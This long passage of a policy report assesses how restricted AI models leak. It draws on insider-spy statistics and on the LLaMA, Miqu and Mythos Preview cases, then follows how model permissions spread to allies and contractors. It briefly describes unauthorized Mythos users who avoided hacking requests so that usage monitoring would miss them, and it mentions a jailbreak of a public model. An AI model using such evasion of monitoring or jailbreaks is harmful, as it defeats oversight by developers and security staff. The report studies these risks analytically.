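The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, almost a year after it happened. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) attributed the theft to lax security on the unit's development network, where users shared administrator passwords, nobody monitored their activity, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The network was nevertheless accredited and met every agency requirement at the time. Accreditation is much of what outsiders know about the networks that host government models.

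The task force added that if a hostile state had received the files and kept them to itself, the CIA might still not have known. That is a strong reason to think that the count of known spies misses some, especially those who steal software. A state that buys a tool wants to use it quietly, and would probably do the same with a stolen model.

A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years for espionage, computer hacking and other crimes, including child pornography offenses. Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

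The NSA lost tools at about the same time. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking software, and in April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later someone used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. The attack disrupted hospitals across England, and the US government later blamed North Korea for it.

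Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so the case may not involve an insider. Suspicion fell on Harold Martin, a contractor arrested in August 2016. According to Jaros and colleagues, he was accused of taking 50 terabytes of material over two decades and keeping it in his home, car and shed. Martin later pleaded guilty to keeping secret documents, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the group. The episode does show how quickly strangers can reuse a leaked tool. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month before EternalBlue became public, but many victims had not installed it. No equivalent patch can stop a leaked model from working.

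The most recent case is that of Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager at a US defense contractor. CyberScoop identified the contractor as Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of L3Harris. Williams stole eight exploit components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant's software was meant only for the US government and selected allies. Williams sold the components to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, under written contracts that included further payments for technical support. He put his employer's loss at $35 million.

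According to SecurityWeek, court documents suggest the buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian firm that advertises large sums for ways to break into phones. Williams reportedly blamed one of Trenchant's developers for a leak and fired him. An insider senior enough to direct suspicion at someone else is hard for a company to catch.

The sale also shows that someone will pay for restricted software from a US supplier and want help using it. A broker who bought a permissive model might well ask for help too. The price could be quite different, though, because an exploit gives access to particular devices, while a stolen model competes with public models that are nearly as good or better.

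### Why insiders leak, and how easily

Three famous leakers took documents rather than tools. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of reports in 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks, hoping to start a public debate about the war. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists files on the agency's surveillance programs in 2013 because he objected to them. Jack Teixeira, a young airman who did computer support in the Air National Guard, posted secret reports on the war in Ukraine to a Discord chat group, largely to impress his online friends. He received a 15-year sentence in 2024, according to BISI's *US–Russia Espionage Dynamics amid the War in Ukraine*. None of the three was senior or had to break into a network from outside.

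Money is nevertheless the most common motive. Jaros and colleagues found it in 40 of the 79 cases with a known motive, and ideology in 25. Revenge and the hope of a better career each appeared in 13. Many people had more than one motive. In 20 of the 83 cases, trouble at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the theft, as it did with Schulte.

Not all of these motives apply to leaking a model. Someone who wants to expose what the military does with AI would probably leak contracts, prompts or reports, because the model's weights would reveal little about how anyone had used it. Someone who wants money, revenge or the admiration of friends has more reason to take the model itself, because the recipient can use it.

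Most insiders also decide to steal only after they have the job. In 74 of the 83 cases, Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the person had chosen the work in order to take material. A careful check at hiring would therefore have missed most of them. The people around them sometimes had a better chance of noticing, since 21 of the 83 talked about the theft to someone not involved. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it.

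### Which group to compare with

Changing the comparison group changes the probability far more than any correction to the official statistics. The 4.2 million clearance holders include about 1.3 million who had no access to secrets in 2019, and many others who rarely see anything a foreign government would pay for.

The rate of spying also differs by clearance level. Of the 67 recent spies in Herbig's data, 26 held a top secret clearance when they began, which is one a year. ODNI counted 1.38 million people eligible at that level, so the rate is about 0.7 per million a year. Only 11 held a secret clearance, and twice as many people were eligible at the lower levels, so the rate there is about 0.15 per million a year. The numbers are small and come from different years, but they fit the idea that people with better access are more likely to become spies, or at least to get caught.

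System administrators, who run an organization's computers and can often open almost any file on them, are a closer match for the people who handle weights. Snowden was one of about 1,000 at the NSA, according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). If the NSA employed that many for ten years and Snowden was the only one to leak, the rate is 1 leak per 10,000 person-years, or 100 per million. Staff who build hacking tools are another plausible comparison, with two known cases, Schulte and Williams, in the ten years to 2025. If American agencies and contractors had 5,000 people in such units (a guess, since the real number is secret), the rate is 40 per million person-years.

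| Comparison group | Known cases | Rate per million person-years | Chance of a leak in 5 years, 500 people | Same, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearance holders | 67 in 26 years | 0.6 | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| Top secret clearance holders | 26 in 26 years | 0.7 | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| Staff of hacking-tool units | 2 in 10 years | 40 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| NSA system administrators | 1 in 10 years | 100 | 22% | 2.5% |

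The estimates in the two lower rows rest on very little data. With only one observed case, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of cases runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. For 500 people over five years, that implies a probability of at least one leak between 0.6 and 75 percent.

The number of administrators is also uncertain. The DOD Office of Inspector General audited the NSA's limits on privileged accounts in 2016. According to journalist Marcy Wheeler's summary of the audit, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, the NSA had no solid record of how many privileged users it had.

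The choice of NSA administrators is also biased, since they come to mind only because of Snowden. Other agencies have administrators too, and most of those agencies have had no famous leak. If the government and its contractors had 20,000 administrators with similar access, the count would arguably include Schulte and Teixeira as well as Snowden. Three cases in about ten years would be a rate of 15 per million administrators per year. For 500 people over five years, the probability of at least one leak would be about 3.7 percent. That seems more sensible than 22 percent, although it depends on another guess about the size of the group.

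The 0.15 percent figure uses the most data and is a fairly good estimate of how often the government discovers a spy among all clearance holders. But few clearance holders have anything like an administrator's access, so relying on that figure for people who can copy weights would be the opposite error. The true figure for them is probably closer to the lower rows of the table than the upper ones.

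### How well the record fits model weights

Of the factors that affect the chance of a leak, developers and agencies have the most control over how many people can copy the weights. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency would replace about 90 percent of its system administrators with automation. At a rate of 100 leaks per million people per year, cutting 1,000 administrators to 100 lowers the five-year chance of a leak from 39 percent to about 5 percent. This assumes that the people who maintain the automation do not gain the same access. For a model, the count also has to include everyone with that access at the developer, the contractor and each classified network that holds a copy.

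A two-person rule like Anthropic's should lower the risk further, because a disgruntled engineer could no longer act alone. Spies do sometimes have accomplices. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for 30 years with the help of his wife, Gwendolyn. But she had no clearance and didn't need one, because he brought the secrets home. Under a two-person rule, a thief would have to recruit or deceive a colleague with the right access, which is harder.

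A model's large file size protects less against insiders than against hackers. PERSEREC's cases suggest that insiders usually carry material out by hand, which limits on outgoing data do not prevent. Jaros and colleagues had information on the method in 45 cases. Seventeen people hid the material in a bag, briefcase or other container, seven hid it under clothing, and ten sent it by email or fax. Another ten memorized what they took, which would be impossible with a trillion parameters. Martin's alleged 50 terabytes could hold about 50 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

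File size may have limited what Schulte took from the CIA. The task force estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a wide range because nobody had monitored the network. It concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder with the finished versions of the tools. That folder was several terabytes, which made it harder to export, but it was also better protected. A large model is about the same size, which is a real obstacle to theft if the host also controls who can attach a drive.

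Catching a leaker quickly matters more for model weights than for documents. A conventional spy keeps handing over new secrets, so an arrest prevents further leaks. Of the 79 people whose careers Jaros and colleagues could date, 32 had been active for two years or less when they were arrested, and 11 for more than ten years. Someone who copies a model may need only one evening, as Schulte did. An arrest two years later would punish the thief and might deter others, but it would come too late to prevent the leak.

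However, the rates in the table cover every kind of secret. For the model to leak, an insider who decides to betray an agency has to choose its weights over the other files within reach, which on a classified network may be more valuable and much easier to carry. If only one in ten such insiders took the weights, the probabilities would fall about tenfold. The reduction should be smaller at the developer, where the weights are among the most valuable things to steal.

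The developer's staff are also the hardest group to assess. Many have no clearance, and nobody publishes a count of uncleared employees with access to weights, or of thefts by them. In at least one related case, prosecutors charged Leon Ding, a Chinese national, in February 2025 with stealing AI secrets from Google. They alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over a year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). The committee's account does not mention weights. If the allegation is right, an employee took a large amount of protected AI material from Google without needing a security clearance or training in espionage.

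Government employees with clearances face more checks. Officials said the government had put about four million clearance holders under continuous vetting, meaning automated reviews of their records, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, 500 people would generate about 113 alerts over five years, while even the NSA administrators' leak rate implies only a 22 percent chance of a single leak. Nearly all the alerts would therefore concern something else, such as an arrest, though they might still help a manager notice someone in trouble. It is unclear how much the whole system lowers the leak rate, because there is no unvetted group with the same access to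 compare with.

The formula also applies to ordinary users, who far outnumber the people who can copy weights. If 100,000 people with top secret clearances used a government model for five years, the rate of 0.7 per million would imply about a 30 percent chance that at least one became a spy whom the government later identified. That person could leak answers or a login, but not the weights.

These rates do not apply to private companies that receive a model before its general release. Their staff may have no clearances and little fear of prosecution. An employee of one such company leaked Miqu, a Mistral model.

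## Three leaks from restricted-access programs: LLaMA, Miqu and Mythos

Developers sometimes withhold a model from the public but give access to a limited group of outsiders, such as researchers, early customers, or companies that want to test their own security. Three of these programs have leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023, Mistral's Miqu in 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. These leaks are the best public evidence of what happens when a developer trusts outsiders with a restricted model, though none involved a permissive government variant.

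### How LLaMA became public

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, on February 24, 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* gives the sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Meta let approved researchers download the models' weights, whereas OpenAI and Google only let outsiders send requests to their best models.

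Researchers had to apply for access to LLaMA, and Meta said it would decide case by case, according to CyberScoop. It invited applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. The license banned commercial use, and it was the only barrier to approved researchers passing on the files. According to The Verge's *Meta AI language model LLaMA leak online misuse*, Meta said it shared the model because few researchers had the resources to train or run large models, which held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation.

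On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them. This removed some copies from the web but could not affect those already on people's computers. Meta defended its way of releasing such models, and a spokesperson told the press that the company shared them so that researchers could help evaluate them.

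In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given its "seemingly minimal" protections. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent redistribution, and whether it had considered hosting the model itself.

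Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access, but the number it approved is not public.

### What people built on LLaMA

On March 10, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It uses *quantization*, which stores each weight with less precision. At the original two bytes per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. At four bits, or half a byte, it loses some quality but takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

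Three days later, a Stanford team announced Alpaca. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, so the team fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. This distillation cost less than $600. The team put a demonstration online and soon took it down. In their letter, the senators attribute the removal to the demonstration's incorrect and troubling answers, though the headline of the article they cite also mentions rising costs.

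At the end of March, researchers from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, which they trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. To respect Meta's license, they at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Anyone with the leaked files could add these differences to Meta's weights and get the complete model.

Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, on July 18, under a license that let almost anyone download and use it, even commercially. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. (The license's acceptable-use policy still excluded military work, which Meta later allowed for US national security agencies.)

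### What the leak caused and what would have happened anyway

Much of this work could have been done without the leak. The teams behind Alpaca and Vicuna were academic researchers, the people Meta's program was meant for, and could probably have got the weights by applying. Gerganov's software contains no weights, and an approved researcher could have written something similar. The leak mainly added users, since thousands of hobbyists could now run, shrink and retrain the models without asking Meta first.

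The leak also gave them a head start of what seems to have been two to five months. In May 2023, developers released other capable models under commercial licenses, such as MosaicML's MPT-7B and the Emirati model Falcon. Llama 2 followed 137 days after the torrent. The two-month estimate may be too low, because LLaMA's popularity encouraged some of the rival projects, which might have come later without the leak.

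It is harder to tell whether the leak pushed Meta toward the open license. Meta had given away models before, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That suggests Meta would have opened Llama 2 anyway. But the leak had shown how much outsiders would improve a model for free and made a strict research license look rather pointless.

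### Whether the LLaMA leak did harm

In a letter about the LLaMA leak, U.S. senators wrote that it had put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors. When a user asked for a message posing as someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. According to the letter, LLaMA also answered requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. Meta had done little to train LLaMA to refuse, so the leak gave everyone a model that would answer almost any request and that Meta could not update. If a permissive government variant leaked, it would also answer almost any request, and its developer could not update the leaked copies.

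However, the letter gives little evidence that people misused LLaMA. Its only example is that some used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The more serious misuses it cites, such as pornographic deepfakes and malware, involve Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer released openly, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts.

Defenders of open models thought the leak did more good than harm, or at least that the senators' response was more dangerous than the leak. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The senators themselves accepted that access to a full model allows research and testing that a closed system does not. Criminals also had other models available. WormGPT, a chatbot sold for fraud in mid-2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

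The second view fits the known facts better, but the facts are incomplete. No one can tell from a scam email which model wrote it, so LLaMA could have contributed to a good deal of fraud without anyone being able to prove it. LLaMA was also weaker than the free version of ChatGPT. The mild outcome is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a model much better than anything available to the public leaked.

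### Miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan. The model's answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early community tests. In one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. The tests were informal but drew a lot of attention to the files.

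Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because the company often published models with only a download link. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023.

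Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which made the leak sound minor, though he had an obvious reason to play it down. The model was old by the standards of early 2024, but in some of the community tests it outperformed Mistral Medium, which the company was then selling.

A *watermark* here is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or answers that shows where a copy came from. If a developer marks each customer's copy differently, it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who had it. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it led him to the customer. It may have, since he knew the source within days, but Mistral had only a few customers to question and could have found out without it.

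The watermark did not stop anyone from using the model. Hobbyists soon converted the files back to a higher-precision format, which makes further training easier, and blended them with other models. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. The watermark evidently did not deter this leaker, though one could still deter a leaker who knows about it and fears being caught.

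As with LLaMA, the leak gave the public only a short head start. In April 2024, less than three months after the leak, Meta released Llama 3, a stronger 70-billion-parameter model that anyone could download.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program to help them find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. The program included 12 named launch partners, counting Anthropic, and about 40 other organizations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

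Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents, but the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which make the basic claim hard to doubt. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group got in with the help of one member's access as a worker for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

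Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Nobody has suggested that the group copied the weights, so this was an access leak, and Anthropic could end it by blocking the group's access.

A reporter seems to have found the group before Anthropic did. *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models. With so few authorized organizations, unfamiliar users should have been relatively easy to spot. But the group had avoided hacking tasks, partly so that Anthropic would not notice it. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that it was building simple websites. Monitoring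 that looks for dangerous requests would probably miss that. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the problem went beyond one product, but the claim comes from a single unnamed person with some reason to boast.

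David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random online group had got in, China must have too. His claim about China is a guess. China has more resources than a group of hobbyists, but the hobbyists' success doesn't show that China tried to get in or succeeded.

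*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House imposed the June export controls, which limited Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The article relies on one unnamed person and does not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

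Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) instead describes the suspicion as a belief that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti says that jailbreak was for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use. If Fortune's version is right, the group may have bypassed the safeguards on a public product and never had Mythos. Neither account connects the suspicion to the forum users Bloomberg described.

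In May, 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity policy, about the episode. They accepted that it was "not model-weight theft" but took it as a sign that restricted models become targets soon after their abilities are known. They wanted a voluntary framework for early access to such models, covering the security of vendors' systems and rapid withdrawal of access.

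Anthropic meanwhile expanded the program in early June, adding about 150 organizations and requiring each to meet its security standards, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. That brought the total to roughly 200. Stricter conditions may make each organization safer, but quadrupling the number of organizations also adds many people and vendors who could let an outsider in. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some early users kept the preview after the June order took newer versions offline.

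### How the three leaks compare

| | LLaMA | Miqu | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaked | Weights | Weights | Access to a hosted model |
| Authorized recipients | Approved researchers, number not public | A few selected customers | About 50 organizations, probably thousands of people |
| Vetting | Application, decided case by case | Mistral chose the customers | Anthropic chose the organizations |
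| Tracing | Nobody publicly identified | Traced to a customer's employee within days | Press reports point to a contractor's employee |
| Could the developer undo it? | No | No | Yes, except for saved answers |
| Time until the leak | 7 days | About 4 months after training ended | Same day, reported after 14 days |

A short list of recipients did not prevent a leak. Mistral gave Miqu to only a few customers, but an employee of one of them leaked it. The number of organizations on a list can be a poor measure of how many people might leak a model. With Mythos, the reported help came from someone at an evaluation contractor, and the published list of launch partners includes no such company.

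The developers mostly vetted institutions. Mistral chose customers and Anthropic chose companies, but neither is known to have checked every person who would use the model. Meta considered individual applications, but it could hardly have examined them closely if it wanted to approve many researchers within days.

These three cases do not establish how often restricted programs fail, since they are well known only because of the leaks. Meta offered another model, OPT-175B, to researchers on request in 2022, and no leak of it drew comparable attention. Demand probably explains part of the difference. OPT-175B was large, expensive to run and not very good, so fewer people wanted a copy. LLaMA was small enough for hobbyists to use, and Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

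Still, the speed of the Mythos leak suggests that private programs are much leakier than the record of cleared insiders implies. If 3,000 people had authorized access for two weeks and leaked at even the rate of NSA administrators, the chance of a leak would be only about 1 percent. The gap is partly because sharing a login takes less effort and nerve than stealing secrets, and the person who does it may not consider it a serious offense.

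### What a classified deployment has in common with them

Claude Gov resembles Miqu in that someone other than the developer holds the weights, while OpenAI's cloud-only deployment is closer to the Mythos arrangement.

Contractors, another common feature, build and maintain much of the software through which soldiers and analysts use these models, and some may need accounts for testing. Each contractor adds people the developer did not choose. With Mythos, Anthropic had logs that could have revealed the forum users, but on a classified network it would depend on the host to notice such users.

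Other features make a classified leak less likely. Most users of Claude Gov could not leak the weights as the LLaMA leaker did, because they never receive them. Those who can copy the weights risk prison if they leak them, while most of Meta's researchers probably risked at most a lawsuit or the loss of their access. A forum member at home also can't connect to an isolated network, so someone inside would have to relay requests and answers, which is slow and easier to notice.

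Isolation does not protect the models that agencies use on commercial clouds for unclassified work. The Mythos case is a closer precedent for these models than for Claude Gov, especially when contractors have accounts.

Watermarks would be more useful to a government than they were to Mistral. If a developer marked each classified site's copy differently, investigators could tell which site a leaked copy came from and focus on the people who had access there. A prosecutor could also use the mark as evidence. But the mark would have to survive quantization and further training, and someone would need to obtain the leaked copy to check it.

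Investigators might never get that chance. The public learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers posted the files, and of the Mythos leak because someone talked to a reporter. These people mostly seem to have been curious, enthusiastic or keen to show off, whereas someone who sold a government model to a foreign state would keep quiet about it.

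## Extension to allied governments and defense contractors

Some spread is deliberate and legal. A developer, or the US government, can decide to give a model to an ally or a defense contractor. More people can then use the model, and in some cases copy it or pass it on.

### The Five Eyes and AUKUS

The *Five Eyes* are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies routinely exchange secrets. Their partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to share intercepted communications. If the U.S. government shared a permissive model with anyone, the other four countries would be the obvious candidates.

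AUKUS is a military partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under its first pillar, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. The second pillar covers joint work on advanced technology, including AI and autonomous systems, cyber operations, quantum technology, undersea systems, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare. A US export license exemption, in force since 2024, removes some of the paperwork for sharing defense technology among the three countries.

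Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already exchanged AI models under the second pillar of AUKUS. At a trial in England in April 2023, they used drones and ground vehicles to search for military targets, retrained the models during flight and swapped them between one another's systems. The trial is not a precedent for sharing a permissive language model, because target-recognition models don't receive requests that they could refuse. But it suggests that the partners could share such a model quickly if they decided to.

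### Sharing answers, accounts or weights

An ally can benefit from a permissive model without using it. For example, an American analyst might use the model to summarize intercepted messages and send the summary to a British colleague. This gives the ally the model's output without giving it an account it could misuse or weights it could lose.

With a hosted account, the ally's staff send requests to a model that the developer or an American contractor runs. The host might see what the ally's spies are asking and could cut off their access in a crisis.

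An ally that wants to avoid both problems needs the weights on its own classified cloud. Some of the infrastructure is already under construction. In July 2024, Australia announced that Amazon Web Services would build a top secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies for at least 2 billion Australian dollars. Amazon also hosts Claude for US agencies, so installing an American model there would probably take little engineering work. The ally could then keep running the model even if Washington objected, and retrain it to refuse less.

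### Meta's widening permission for Llama

Meta's Llama models are the best-documented case of a military permission spreading to allies. Their acceptable-use policy prohibited warfare, espionage and nuclear applications. On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024).

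In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring Llama to government agencies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon. He argued that American security would benefit if the world built on American open models rather than Chinese ones. He also wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully. The announcement did not list permitted military tasks or include a plan for monitoring them.

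Before the end of 2024, Meta extended the exception to the other Five Eyes states and their private contractors. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. In ten months the exception had grown from one country to ten. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, wrote that Meta would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government.

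Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, said that governments can run Llama at various levels of classification, fine-tune it on their own secret data and put tailored versions on devices in the field. OpenAI rules out that last use for its own models. Because no data has to pass through Meta, the company cannot see what a defense ministry does with Llama or whether it has trained it not to refuse requests.

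However, the weights were already public, so only users who respected Meta's policy needed the permission. Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a Llama model, according to GZERO Media. Reuters broke that story three days before Meta announced the exception for US agencies. The timing may be a coincidence, but the old ban had become hard to defend because it restrained Lockheed Martin but not researchers linked to the Chinese military.

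Llama is therefore better evidence of how permissions spread than of how models spread. After making an exception for the US government, Meta extended it to the closest US allies within two months and to a wider group within a year. Each step required little more than a blog post. The developer of a closed model would also have to decide whether to hand over the model's weights, which is a much bigger commitment.

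### Closed models and allied governments

Developers of closed models seem to have been more cautious with allies than with the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards on the US military's unclassified systems. Google's later deal for classified work requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters and gives it no veto over the government's requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. No public record shows an allied government with similar terms, though a classified contract could contain them.

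When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it said it had built the models exclusively for US national security customers. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July. Neither memorandum describes a special model. Anthropic's is mainly about public services, while OpenAI's also mentions defense and security as areas where Britain might use AI.

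Google has a larger British military contract. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Defence signs £400m sovereign cloud deal with Google* describes a secure cloud platform for the armed forces with strict controls on data. These controls determine where information may go, but not what a model will answer. The ministry could run a permissive model on the platform, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it has one.

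In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven system for the command that runs its military operations. The alliance said the system uses large language models but did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how permissive they are. Later that year, NATO bought an isolated Google cloud for a training and analysis center.

Mythos is the closest known case of a more permissive model being available to allies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes version 5.1 as having "relaxed safeguards" and being available only to members of Project Glasswing. The program is for cybersecurity, so the relaxed safeguards presumably concern requests about hacking. They don't imply that Mythos would help an ally choose bombing targets or monitor dissidents.

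Anthropic has not published a full list of Project Glasswing's foreign members. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), Anthropic declined to name the roughly 150 organizations it was adding, but said they were based in 15 countries and worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list with Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. The list includes India and Switzerland, which are not treaty allies of the United States.

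Most of these organizations are probably companies. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* cites unnamed sources who said access would go to the Five Eyes, NATO, and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK. If that is right, some allied governments have Mythos too, but the sources did not specify which agencies have it or what they may do with it.

Britain's access has since shrunk. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, evaluated Mythos Preview in April 2026, when many other European agencies felt left out, as Gizmodo reported. In the institute's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British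 officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so withholding Mythos 5.1 may have been a single decision rather than a policy.

The European Union had to wait longer. By May, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting Mythos, while OpenAI was already sharing its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the Commission's AI Office and European governments, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the end of that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, when version 5.1 was already out.

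Anthropic may not have been free to move faster. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the White House controls who gets Mythos outside the United States. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the June export controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. On June 30, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of pre-approved US agencies and Glasswing members.

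| Recipient | Model or service | What the recipient gets | Looser refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine allied states, NATO and EU institutions | Llama | Weights | Not as supplied, but the recipient can train refusals away |
| Glasswing members in about 15 countries | Mythos | Access to a hosted model | Yes, probably only for cybersecurity |
| European Commission and European governments | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Probably access to a hosted model | Probably, for cybersecurity |
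| British defense ministry | Google Cloud | A cloud platform | No sign of it |
| NATO | Maven | Software that includes language models | Unknown |

So far, allies have received open-weight models with ordinary refusals or hosted models that refuse less. No ally is confirmed to have received the weights of a permissive closed model, which would be the hardest kind of transfer to undo.

### How contractors pass models on

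Most soldiers who use a language model reach it through an *integrator*, a contractor that builds the model into other software. In the Maven Smart System, for example, an officer asks a question, and Palantir's software collects the relevant data, adds prewritten instructions and sends everything to a model on a classified cloud. The software then displays the answer or passes it to the next step in a *workflow*, a series of automated tasks. The officer does not need to know which company's model produced the answer.

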